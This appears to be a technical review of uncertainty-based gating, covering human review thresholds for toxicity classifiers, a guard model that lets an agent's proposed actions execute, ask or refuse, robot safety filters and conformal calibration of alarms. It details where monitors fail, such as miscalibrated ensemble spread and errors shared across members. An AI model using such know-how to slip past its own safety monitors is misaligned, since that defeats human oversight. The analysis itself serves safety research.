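Suppose a miss costs 100, a wrongful block costs 10 and a review that finds the true label costs 1. For an input with a calibrated score p, the expected costs are:

- allow: 100p
- block: 10(1 − p)
- review: 1

Allowing a comment has the lowest expected loss when its averaged score is below 0.01, blocking does when the score is above 0.90, and review does in between. The review range runs from r/m to 1 − r/b, where r is the loss from a review, m from a miss and b from a wrongful block. The rule uses neither member spread nor the standard error, so inputs A and B, which have the same averaged score of 0.20, both go to review. Spread could help here only by improving the score.

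| Score | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Saving from review | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 9.95 | −0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 4 | 0.048 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 8 | 7 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.048 |

A review saves the cost of the cheaper automatic action minus the cost of the review itself. If moderators cannot review the whole range, they should start where the saving is largest, at a score of about 0.09. Under the uncertain-first rule they would start at 0.50, where a review saves only half as much as at 0.10, and under the toxic-first rule at 0.95, where a review costs more than the cheaper automatic action.

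If a miss and a wrongful block are equally harmful, a review saves the most at a score of 0.5, so the uncertain-first rule gives the best order. If only a moderator may remove a comment, every unreviewed comment stays up. A review then saves 100p − 1, which rises with the score, so the toxic-first rule is best. With calibrated scores and a perfect moderator, there is no need for the mixture of the two rules that Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying in this situation.

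Real moderators make mistakes, and people often disagree about what is toxic. Suppose a moderator gives the wrong label 5% of the time, whatever the comment. A review then has an expected cost of 1 + 5p + 0.5(1 − p), and the review range shrinks to scores between about 0.016 and 0.59. Above 0.59, blocking at once has a lower expected cost, because a moderator would occasionally let a toxic comment through at a cost of 100.

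Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, treat human disagreement as a reason for review. They train one network to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much human annotators would disagree about it. They then apply conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to set thresholds that bound the error rate if new cases resemble the held-out ones. Moderators can choose how much predicted disagreement triggers a review. Human disagreement can be high even when the spread among ensemble members is low, since ten networks can all predict that a comment will divide its readers. One more moderator may not settle such a case, so the cost of 1 for finding the true label may be too low.

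### What it is worth to resolve a disagreement

Member spread matters when the gate can consult a source that shows which member is right without revealing the label. Suppose no human review is available. At an averaged score of 0.20, the expected cost is 20 for allowing a comment and 8 for blocking it, so the gate blocks both A and B.

Now suppose a second source reveals which member's probability is correct, and each of the five is equally likely to be the one. For A, the gate can then choose a different action for each answer:

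| Correct probability | Cheaper action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | allow | 2 |
| 0.03 | allow | 3 |
| 0.05 | allow | 5 |
| 0.10 | block | 9 |
| 0.80 | block | 2 |

For A, the average loss is 4.2, so the source is worth up to 3.8. For B, every member gives 0.20, so the source leaves the expected loss at 8.

Write C(p) for the cost of the cheaper action, the smaller of 100p and 10(1 − p). The value of resolving the disagreement is

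C(p̄) − mean of C(p_m).

Replacing C(p) with p(1 − p) gives the variance of the scores, and replacing it with the entropy H(p) gives the mutual information, but only the version with C(p) uses the gate's actual costs. If the ensemble had a hundred members with scores in the same proportions, the value for A would still be 3.8, but the standard error would be much smaller.

Spread is a rough guide to this value. If half the members give 0.20 and half give 0.90, the spread is about 0.35, but the gate blocks the comment whichever half is right, so resolving the disagreement is worth nothing. If half give 0.01 and half give 0.17, the spread is about 0.08, but the best action depends on which half is right, and the value is 4.35. Disagreement matters only if the members' scores fall on both sides of the score at which the gate changes its action, here about 0.09.

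Learning the true label, by contrast, is worth 8 for both A and B, because it removes the whole expected cost. If a perfect review costs 1, the second source is worth nothing even for A, because all five scores fall in the review range. If a review costs 5, the source is worth 1.6 for A and still nothing for B. Spread is therefore most useful when human review is expensive and a cheaper source can settle the disagreement, as when a gate sends uncertain cases to a larger model.

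Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, compared the averaged score with the spread as ways to choose cases for human review. Their ensembles examined retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease. Doctors saw every positive case, so the researchers had to choose only which negative cases to recheck. They ranked these either by how close the averaged score was to the decision threshold or by the variance of the members' scores.

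With an ensemble of ten, rechecking 5% of the negatives reduced misses by 29.1%, to 1,918, when the cases were selected by averaged score, and by 26.1%, to 1,997, when they were selected by variance. Combining both selections found few additional misses, so the variance added little to the average. This fits the cost rule, since a doctor rechecks a case to find its true label.

Tan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the averaged score, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. They assume that the members' scores follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) and that its two parameters have the same sum for every input. The variance then depends only on the mean, so two inputs with the same long-run average must have the same long-run spread. This assumption rules out pairs such as A and B, where spread could have added information.

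### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

Review decisions also arise for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard model that checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. It allows harmless actions, refuses harmful ones such as leaking data, and asks the user about actions that may be acceptable but are unclear, such as a payment with no amount or a request to delete a file when two files have the same name.

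The guard is a language model with 4 billion parameters. Its data consist of 9,203 proposed actions from office software and public benchmarks, including 1,436 for testing. Two language models labelled each action. The researchers chose the final label where the two labels differed, and checked the whole test set.

For each action, the guard gives probabilities p_E, p_A and p_R to execute, ask and refuse. If refuse is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it computes

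q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ. If not, it asks. Raising τ produces more questions without retraining the model.

| Model | Accuracy | Asked when it should execute | Executed when it should ask | Harmful actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, τ = 0.68 | 91.02% | 5.05% | 4.96% | 92.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.70% | 13.52% | 14.75% | 82.11% |
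| GPT-5.5 | 69.78% | 8.33% | 27.46% | 51.96% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because the other models received instructions but no training on this labelling scheme. On an email service absent from its training data, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.35%, against 80.81% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also asked unnecessarily in 16.49% of the cases it should have executed. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.68 using the test set, but one chosen on separate data gave almost the same results.

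If q were calibrated, τ would be the right threshold when wrongly executing an action is τ/(1 − τ) times as harmful as asking an unnecessary question. At 0.68 the ratio is about 2 to 1, while a ratio of 100 to 1 would require a threshold of 0.99. The researchers instead minimised the sum of the two error rates, which weighs both equally for every service. This gave thresholds of 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. These differences don't come from how harmful a mistake would be, although the researchers interpret them as greater caution for riskier services.

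The formula for q also ignores the probability of refusal. If the guard gives 0.46 to execute, 0.09 to ask and 0.45 to refuse, q is 0.84 and the action goes ahead, although the guard rates it almost as likely to be unacceptable as harmless. A rule that weighed how bad each error is would select "ask". Safety Sentry uses a single model, so it has no member spread to flag such a case.

### Careful Judge: a threshold that rises with disagreement

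In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use disagreement to decide when to consult a person. Their system starts with an existing classifier and learns from human answers how to correct it. The correction is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that lets an answer about one input change the predictions for similar inputs.

The system also trains several versions of the correction, each without one part of the human answers. It then sets a confidence threshold for each new input:

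1. Keep the versions that agree with the main system's label, and let W be their share of the total weight.
2. Test each of these on a case from the part it did not train on. Its error score is 0 if it is right and its confidence if it is wrong.
3. Take a high quantile of the error scores, at level (1 − ε/2)/W, where ε is the error rate the user will tolerate.
4. Add the largest amount by which the main system's confidence exceeds that of any agreeing version, or zero if it exceeds none.
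5. Accept the system's label if its confidence is above the result. Otherwise ask a person.

Disagreement raises the threshold in two ways. Versions that assign the other label reduce W, which raises the quantile, and versions that assign the same label with less confidence increase the amount added in step 4. With ε at 5%, the quantile level exceeds 1 when W falls below 97.5%. The threshold is then infinite, so a person always decides. If all versions have equal weight, this happens when one version in 20 assigns the other label, or three in 100. The rule depends on the share of versions that assign the other label and does not divide by √M.

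These versions are less independent than the members of a deep ensemble because they correct the same classifier and use mostly the same human answers. They can therefore all make the same mistake if those answers do not reveal it.

The researchers compared the system with selective escalation, which calibrates the original classifier's confidence without correcting its predictions. The table shows results for a tolerated error rate of 5%. Human queries include the answers used for training and calibration.

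| Task | Human queries, Careful Judge | Human queries, selective escalation | Final error, Careful Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 21.5% | 54.0% | 3.71% |
| Collisions in driving | 26.6% | 50.3% | 4.36% |
| Workplace hazards in video | 21.7% | 57.1% | 3.79% |
| Whether a robot should act | 50.8% | 90.5% | 4.76% |

The hate-speech figures are for Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, on text written by language models. A version of Careful Judge that stopped learning after an initial set of human answers needed 28.3% on that task, so continued learning explains part of the saving. None of the experiments removed the disagreement terms from the threshold, so the contribution of those terms is unknown.

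In theory, the final error rate stays below ε on average at every step if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the human answers are correct. The experiments used approximations that this guarantee doesn't cover. Across eight hate-speech classifiers, the average final error ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, so at least one exceeded the 5% target.

The guarantee also counts a miss and a wrongful block as equal errors. About 2.5% of the news comments in Kivlichan and colleagues' study are toxic, so a gate could allow them all without human review and still meet a 5% error target. With the losses used above, the average loss would be 2.5 per comment, compared with 1 if humans reviewed every comment.

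## Robots that slow down, stop or hand over control

A robot about to hit something has to act at once. When its gate raises an alarm, the robot may slow down, switch to a safer action, stop or give control to a person. Several robotics teams have used disagreement among ensemble members to trigger this alarm. They mostly use the undivided spread or something close to it, and the harder problem has been deciding how much disagreement is enough.

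### A collision penalty that grows with disagreement

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, an early example, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained small drones and a model car to avoid obstacles using only a camera. The robots had to crash to learn what a collision looks like, and the researchers wanted those crashes to happen at low speed.

Their predictor is an ensemble of small neural networks, each trained on a resampled copy of the data. Each network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and estimates whether the plan would end in a collision. The networks also use dropout, which switches off random units and so adds further variation to the predictions. A network's raw output f can be any number, and the logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns it into a probability. With f̄ for the mean of the raw outputs and s for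 their standard deviation, the cautious estimate of the collision probability is

P = L(f̄ + λs),

where λ sets the degree of caution. The planner then gives every candidate plan a cost,

cost = task cost + P × c × speed²,

where c is the weight on collisions. It picks the plan with the lowest cost, carries out the first step and plans again. When the members disagree, P rises and slower plans become more attractive.

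Kahn and colleagues add the spread before the logistic function because probabilities near 0 differ little even when the members' raw outputs differ widely. If half the members give a collision probability of 0.001 and half give 0.10, adding twice the spread to the average probability yields 0.15. Adding twice the spread to the average raw output and then applying the logistic function yields 0.54.

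The simulation used 50 networks, and the real robots, which had to decide in real time, used only 5. Replacing s with s/√M would have made the same penalty about 7 times smaller in simulation and 2.2 times smaller on the robots. Dividing s instead by the square root of the total number of dropout runs would have weakened the penalty further.

Suppose the five scores of input A from the first section are collision probabilities, λ is 1 and c is 5. The car's target speed is 1.2 m/s, and the task cost is the squared difference from that speed. If P is the same at every speed, the total cost is lowest at 1.2/(1 + 5P) m/s.

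| Networks | Added to the mean | Collision estimate P | Chosen speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 50 | nothing | 0.10 | 0.81 m/s |
| 5 | s | 0.47 | 0.36 m/s |
| 5 | s/√5 | 0.22 | 0.57 m/s |
| 50 | s | 0.42 | 0.39 m/s |
| 50 | s/√50 | 0.12 | 0.74 m/s |

When the penalty uses the standard error of 50 networks, the car drives almost as fast as if it ignored their disagreement. A larger λ would compensate as long as the number of networks stayed the same. But if an engineer tuned λ on s/√50 in simulation and then used five networks on the real car, the penalty would be about three times as heavy.

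In simulation, a drone with λ = 0 came close to its target speed of 0.5 m/s but had high-speed crashes during training. Positive values of λ lowered the crash speeds, but overly large values left the drone slower even at the end of training. To test whether any penalty would have the same effect, Kahn and colleagues replaced the spread-based penalty λs with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone slower but no safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer, but it performed its task badly. The spread therefore gave the planner some information about where caution was needed, which a constant penalty could not provide.

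The real-world evidence is more limited. A drone with λ = 2 had substantially fewer crashes than one with λ = 0, especially at higher speeds, but took longer to approach its target speed. The car with λ = 1 had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and drove about as fast as without the penalty, but this result comes from only two experiments per setting.

### EnsembleDAgger's doubt rule

Disagreement can also determine who is in control. In *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), an ensemble learns to imitate an expert while the two share control of a system. The ensemble may act only if its average action is close to the expert's and the variance of its members' actions is below a limit χ (the doubt rule). If the doubt rule fails, the expert acts, and the two actions need not be compared.

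The rule treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Menda and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts avoid hazards, so a situation unlike the expert's demonstrations is more likely to be near a hazard. The assumption is weaker for tasks such as parking beside a wall, where the expert often works close to a hazard and the members of the learner's ensemble may agree even near it.

They used ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum. With a fixed χ, dividing the variance by ten would have let the learner act at ten times as much disagreement. In their comparison, however, they reset χ before each episode so that the learner could act in a set share of all possible states, which means dividing the variance would have changed nothing.

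### A filter that avoids what its model cannot predict

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, go further and use disagreement to plan how to avoid failures. Their filter checks every action that a person or control program proposes and replaces any that might lead to a failure.

The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier labels latent states as failures or not. However, the world model can make confident but wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that the training data didn't cover, and the model predicts that the car will suddenly be somewhere safe.

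Seo and colleagues train a small, separate ensemble on the same data to detect such predictions. Each member predicts a normal distribution over the next latent state. The ensemble has ten members for a simulated car and five for the robot arms. An ensemble of complete world models would need much more computation, and its members would be hard to train together because the latent state changes during training.

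The disagreement score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

D = H(average of the members' distributions) − mean of H(each member's distribution),

where H is a type of entropy that is easy to compute for normal distributions. The formula has the same structure as the mutual information in the first section. Suppose two members predict positions 2 cm apart. If each also predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, their distributions hardly overlap and D is 0.67. If each predicts noise of 2 cm, D is only 0.12, because a gap of 2 cm is then unremarkable. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases.

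Like mutual information, D stays the same if every member is copied, but it has an upper limit that depends on M. When the members predict equal noise and their distributions do not overlap, D equals the logarithm of M, which is 1.6 for five members and 2.3 for ten. A threshold chosen for one ensemble size may therefore be wrong for another.

The filter learns a safety value for each state, which is the smallest safety margin the robot would encounter from there on if it acted as safely as possible. It also learns a fallback policy that chooses those safest actions. During this training, any step with D above a threshold ε counts as a failure. The filter therefore learns to turn away before the robot reaches a state from which every action is either dangerous or unpredictable. In use, it follows this rule:

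1. Predict the result of the proposed action. If D is at most ε and the safety value is above a small margin, carry out the action.
2. Otherwise, carry out the fallback action, provided that its own D is at most ε.
3. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, halt and ask a person to take over.

### Setting the threshold from 99 safe runs

Seo and colleagues choose ε by conformal calibration, which needs only a ranked list of scores. Suppose an engineer has 99 safe runs that the models did not train on, and wants an alarm in at most 5% of future safe runs.

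1. Compute the disagreement at every step of each run and keep the highest value, so that each run has one score.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate (1 − α)(N + 1) and round up to a whole number, where N is the number of runs and α is the tolerated rate. Here this is 0.95 × 100 = 95.
4. Use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, and sound the alarm whenever the disagreement exceeds it.

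If a new safe run resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%, or at most 5% if scores tie.

The procedure uses only the order of the scores, so their units don't affect the alarms. If the engineer multiplies every score by 1,000, takes its logarithm or divides it by √5, the threshold changes in the same way and the alarm sounds in the same runs. The member spread and the standard error therefore give the same alarms after calibration, but the engineer has to repeat the procedure if M changes.

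Keeping only the highest score from each run also avoids the extra false alarms that come from repeated checks, because that score covers the whole run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses the same method for robots that imitate human demonstrations and calls it simple but conservative.

With fewer than 19 calibration runs, step 3 gives a rank higher than the number of runs, so no finite threshold can guarantee a 5% rate. With 20 runs, the correct threshold is the highest score, which a new safe run exceeds with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. Using the 19th score instead, because 0.95 × 20 = 19, would give a rate of 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses this kind of uncorrected quantile and therefore treats its stated error level as approximate.

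The 5% is also an average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have collected. For one set of 99 runs, the long-run false-alarm rate can easily be from about 2% to 10%.

The limit on false alarms holds only if new safe runs resemble the ones used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also calibrates on safe runs alone, but warns that changes in the surroundings, the operator's behaviour, the hardware or the sensors can invalidate the guarantee. For example, a new lamp in the workshop might raise the disagreement in every run, and the alarm could sound in far more than 5% of safe runs.

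The procedure also does not improve a poor signal. If the signal were a random number, the procedure would still produce alarms in 5% of safe runs, but it would detect only 5% of the failures.

### Calibrating for misses, and planning the fallback

An engineer with examples of dangerous situations can apply the same ranking to them to limit misses instead. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tuned warning systems for drivers and for robotic grasping this way in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their method needs as few as 1/ε examples for a miss rate of ε, so 20 would be enough for 5%. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the examples are states that people flagged as errors, and the robot gives a warning when its current state is close enough to one of them. The same rank formula limits how often the robot gives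 no warning in a state that a person would have flagged.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, put a number on what happens when conditions change. They calibrate on runs in which a robot's vision system failed, and show that the chance of missing such a failure is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where δ is the chosen error rate and n is the number of failures in the calibration data. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that calibration and use assign to the same event. With 99 failures, δ = 4% and no change in conditions, the limit is 5%. A change with a TV of 0.20 raises it to 25%. In practice nobody knows the TV, so the formula shows how fast the guarantee weakens but does not tell an engineer how much of it is left.

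The bound holds for any anomaly signal, however poor, because a signal that barely reacts to failures gets a low threshold, which causes many false alarms. Sinha and colleagues also point out that the response to an alarm can itself be dangerous, for example if a drone loses its camera over a busy road and lands there. At every step, their planner therefore keeps a backup plan for reaching a safe place without the camera. In one simulation, a drone that looked for such a plan only after the failure had to crash-land in the unsafe area.

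### How the filter performed

Seo and colleagues scored each run by the disagreement that 95% of its steps stay below, or 90% in their hardware test, instead of by its highest disagreement. The highest value was so noisy that it produced high thresholds, and the filter then missed many unfamiliar situations. The change weakens the guarantee. For the hardware test, at least 90% of new safe runs should have no more than a tenth of their steps above the threshold, so the filter could override a safe operator several times in one run without violating the guarantee.

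The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data were 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden area. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%, although the disagreement scores had not changed. Lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states wrongly flagged to 15%.

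In a second test, the training data included a few failures. A filter without the disagreement term mistook 30% of unsafe states for safe ones, while the full filter mistook 5%. With enough failures in the training data, both filters had a balanced accuracy of 97%, so the disagreement term helped mainly by compensating for missing examples of failure.

In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table covers 1,000 starting positions.

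| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Seo and colleagues prefer the divergence because the variance made the filter too cautious. The plain variance had slightly fewer failures, but a gap of two percentage points in 1,000 trials could be chance. Going by the measured rates, the variance is better only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as running out of time.

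The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which the player has to remove a block without toppling the tower. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences, all of which had originally toppled it. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the full filter and in 82% without the disagreement term, even though the researchers had given the 82% version a stricter safety margin. Because every sequence was a known failure, the replays do not show how often the filter interferes with safe play. In a separate demonstration, the system kept working when the target block had a new colour, and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

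Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when disagreement is low. Their separate ensemble may also give a wrong estimate of the reliability of the world model it monitors. The conformal guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps, so it doesn't limit how often the robot will fail.

### Good ranking, wrong scale

Conformal calibration uses data to set how much disagreement triggers the alarm. A designer might instead take the measured disagreement at face value and set the alarm at, say, two standard deviations. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested whether the measurement is reliable enough to use this way, using a published model of a four-legged robot.

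The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, learns to predict a robot's movements so that a control program can practise in simulation. A follow-up version uses an ensemble of five predictors and lowers the control program's reward wherever their predictions differ. Singh rebuilt the predictor and confirmed that its outputs and training gradients matched those of the released code. The original claim that the model makes better long-range predictions when trained on its own earlier predictions held for all ten recorded episodes, when each was left out of training in turn.

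The spread of the released ensemble was far too small, and the average error one step ahead was 8.3 times as large. If the spread were correct and the errors normally distributed, 68% of the errors would be within one standard deviation, but only 16% were. Singh compared this version with two kinds of rebuilt ensemble.

| Ensemble of five | Squared error relative to what the spread implies, one step ahead | Factor needed for 68% coverage, one step ahead | Factor needed, 100 steps ahead |
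|---|---|---|---|
| Released, shared trunk | 174 | 6.6 | 31 |
| Rebuilt, shared trunk | 7.6 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Rebuilt, independent networks | 2.6 | not measured | not measured |

The members of a shared-trunk ensemble share 89% of their parameters and differ only in a small output layer, so their predictions can differ only through how their output layers use the trunk's output. Fully independent networks came closest to the right scale but still understated the error. They also have 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. The rebuilt rows come from four trajectories in two episodes, and the first row comes from 20 trajectories that the released version may have been trained on.

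The gap widens in longer forecasts because the released code averages the five members' predictions after each step and feeds the average back to all of them. This removes the differences that had built up between them. At 100 steps only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%.

Each member also predicts its own noise, and this prediction was even worse, at 1,827 times smaller than the error. Singh traces this to the training objective. The code draws a random value from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. The average penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², where μ is the predicted mean and σ the predicted noise, so a smaller σ always lowers the penalty, whatever the real noise is.

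Even so, the disagreement ranked the errors well. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps, and it ranked the errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

A wrongly scaled spread is a serious problem for an alarm set in standard deviations. Suppose a gate stops the robot when a predicted joint angle comes within two standard deviations of a limit. If errors are normal and the spread is correct, the error exceeds that margin 5% of the time. If the spread is 6.6 times too small, the error exceeds it about 76% of the time, and using the standard error, s/√5, raises that to 89%. Multiplying the spread by 6.6 corrects the margin one step ahead, but 100 steps ahead it would still be almost five times too small. A classifier's gate that adds two spreads to the averaged score relies on the same untested assumption about the spread's size.

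Singh fitted a separate correction factor for each forecast distance on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. For the released version, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68% at every distance. If the errors were normally distributed, two standard deviations would then have covered 95% of them, but at 100 steps they covered only 84% because very large errors were too common. An alarm meant to flag the largest 5% of errors would have flagged 16%. On episodes that the rebuilt models had not seen, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 tests. The study covers one robot and one way of walking, and Singh did not train a control program, so it is unknown how much the wrong scale would harm the robot's behaviour.

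## Errors that every member shares

Singh's five robot predictors shared most of their parameters, and their spread was far smaller than their error. Members that share no parameters can still make the same error, for instance if they learned from the same mislabelled examples. If every member gives an unsafe input a score of 0.02, no formula applied to the scores can reveal the mistake. How much this matters depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

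### The variance of an average of correlated errors

Suppose each member's score equals the input's true probability plus an error with two independent parts, c, which is the same for every member, and e_m, which is specific to member m. If σ is the standard deviation of a member's total error across inputs and ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, then c has variance ρσ² and each e_m has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

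Averaging leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the individual parts by M. The error of the averaged score therefore has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

As M grows, this approaches ρσ², not zero. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for members that are either right or wrong, with p(1 − p) in place of σ², where p is the chance that a member is right.

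The member spread contains only the individual parts, because c shifts every score equally and cancels when we subtract the average. The spread is typically σ√(1 − ρ), and the standard error is the spread divided by √M. The table uses σ = 0.2.

| Correlation ρ | Members | Typical error of the averaged score | Member spread | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
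| 0 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.165 | 0.126 | 0.057 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.006 |

When members' errors are uncorrelated, the standard error equals the typical error of the averaged score. At a correlation of 0.6, going from five members to a hundred makes the averaged score slightly better but its standard error much more misleading. The score's typical error is about three standard errors with five members and twelve with a hundred. If the errors are normal, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true probability about 50% of the time with five members and 13% with a hundred.

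Using the undivided spread avoids that deterioration but doesn't solve the problem. As the correlation between members' errors rises from 0 to 0.9, the spread falls by two thirds, while the error of a five-member average more than doubles. For members of a given accuracy, an alarm based on spread is therefore least likely to sound when they share most of their error.

The scores also do not determine ρ. A spread of 0.126 fits both σ = 0.2 with a correlation of 0.6 and σ = 0.126 with no correlation. In the second case, the average of a hundred members is off by only 0.013. Distinguishing the two cases requires labelled data.

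### Measured correlations between language models

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses the loss from correlation as an effective number of independent members, which is M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ) for M members with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, five members count as 1.5 and a hundred as 1.66, and no ensemble can exceed 1/ρ, or 1.67.

Real language models come close to this example. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions as possible label errors, and removing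 those questions changed the average error per question by 5.3%.

The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Asking one model the same question repeatedly therefore gives much less independent information than asking different models, though even different models give little.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered multiple-choice questions about Colombian law wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes did not show which one. The comparison with the best model is somewhat unfair, since identifying that model also requires knowing the answers.

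Choosing members from different developers seems to help a little. In the largest data set in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 349 models, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. In the two smaller sets the difference was about 2 points. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, so replacing weak members with strong ones may reduce diversity.

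### Visible and invisible error

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a language model's error an ensemble's disagreement can reveal. Their models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model has some loss, E. The rest is avoidable, and for an ensemble it splits in two:

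average member loss − E = (average member loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E).

The pooled loss is the loss of the members' combined prediction. The first bracket is the visible error. It shows up as disagreement among the members, and combining their predictions removes it. The second bracket is the invisible error, which remains in the combined prediction.

Squared error splits in the same way. With five members, σ = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6, each member's mean squared error is 0.04. The averaged score has a mean squared error of 0.0272, and the remaining 0.0128 is the variance of the members around it. This underestimates the variance across all possible members, because the average is calculated from the same five scores. Ravanbakhsh and his co-authors correct for this by a factor of S/(S − 1), where S is the number of members. Here the correction gives 0.0128 × 5/4 = 0.016, which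 is 40% of each member's mean squared error.

Predictions were mostly combined by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the result to sum to 1. The visible error then depends only on the predictions, so it can be computed without knowing the next token. Averaging the probabilities directly gave similar trends, as did mutual information.

The study covers 72 comparisons of public models, the largest between two models with 671 billion parameters each, and a family of small models that the researchers trained themselves. Most of the test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce overlap with the training data. The table shows the public families whose members differ only in their random seed. DataDecide appears twice because the study used versions trained on C4, which is web text, and versions trained on Dolma, which also includes books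 and code.

| Family | Members per ensemble | Parameters per member | Visible share, smallest to largest | Exponent, visible error | Exponent, invisible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6–10 | 14–405 million | 8.1% to 11.7% | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, C4 | 3 | 7 million–1.3 billion | 5.3% to 11.8% | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 3 | 191 million–1.3 billion | 9.5% to 11.6% | 0.152 | 0.256 |
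| Delphi | 3 | 447 million–9.7 billion | 9.3% to 14.4% | 0.200 | 0.326 |

A family's error is proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is the family's exponent. For Delphi, making the models ten times as large reduces the visible error by 37% and the invisible error by 53%. The exponents are approximate. For example, a different fit gave an exponent of 0.138 for Pythia's visible error, and across all families the values ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20.

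More than 85% of the avoidable error is invisible even for the largest models in the table. If these were squared errors, visible shares of 5% to 15% would correspond to correlations of 0.95 to 0.85, which are higher than in the worked example.

As models get larger, the invisible error falls faster than the visible error, so disagreement reveals a growing share of the members' mistakes. At the larger public model sizes, disagreement also located the avoidable error better than the entropy of a single model's prediction did. Disagreement still shrinks in absolute terms, as it did in Kirsch's wider networks, so engineers would have to reset an alarm threshold for larger models.

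How fast the visible share grows depends on E, which nobody knows exactly. The table uses the highest value in the researchers' range, which gives the largest shares. With the lowest value, Delphi's share would rise only from 7.6% to 8.7%.

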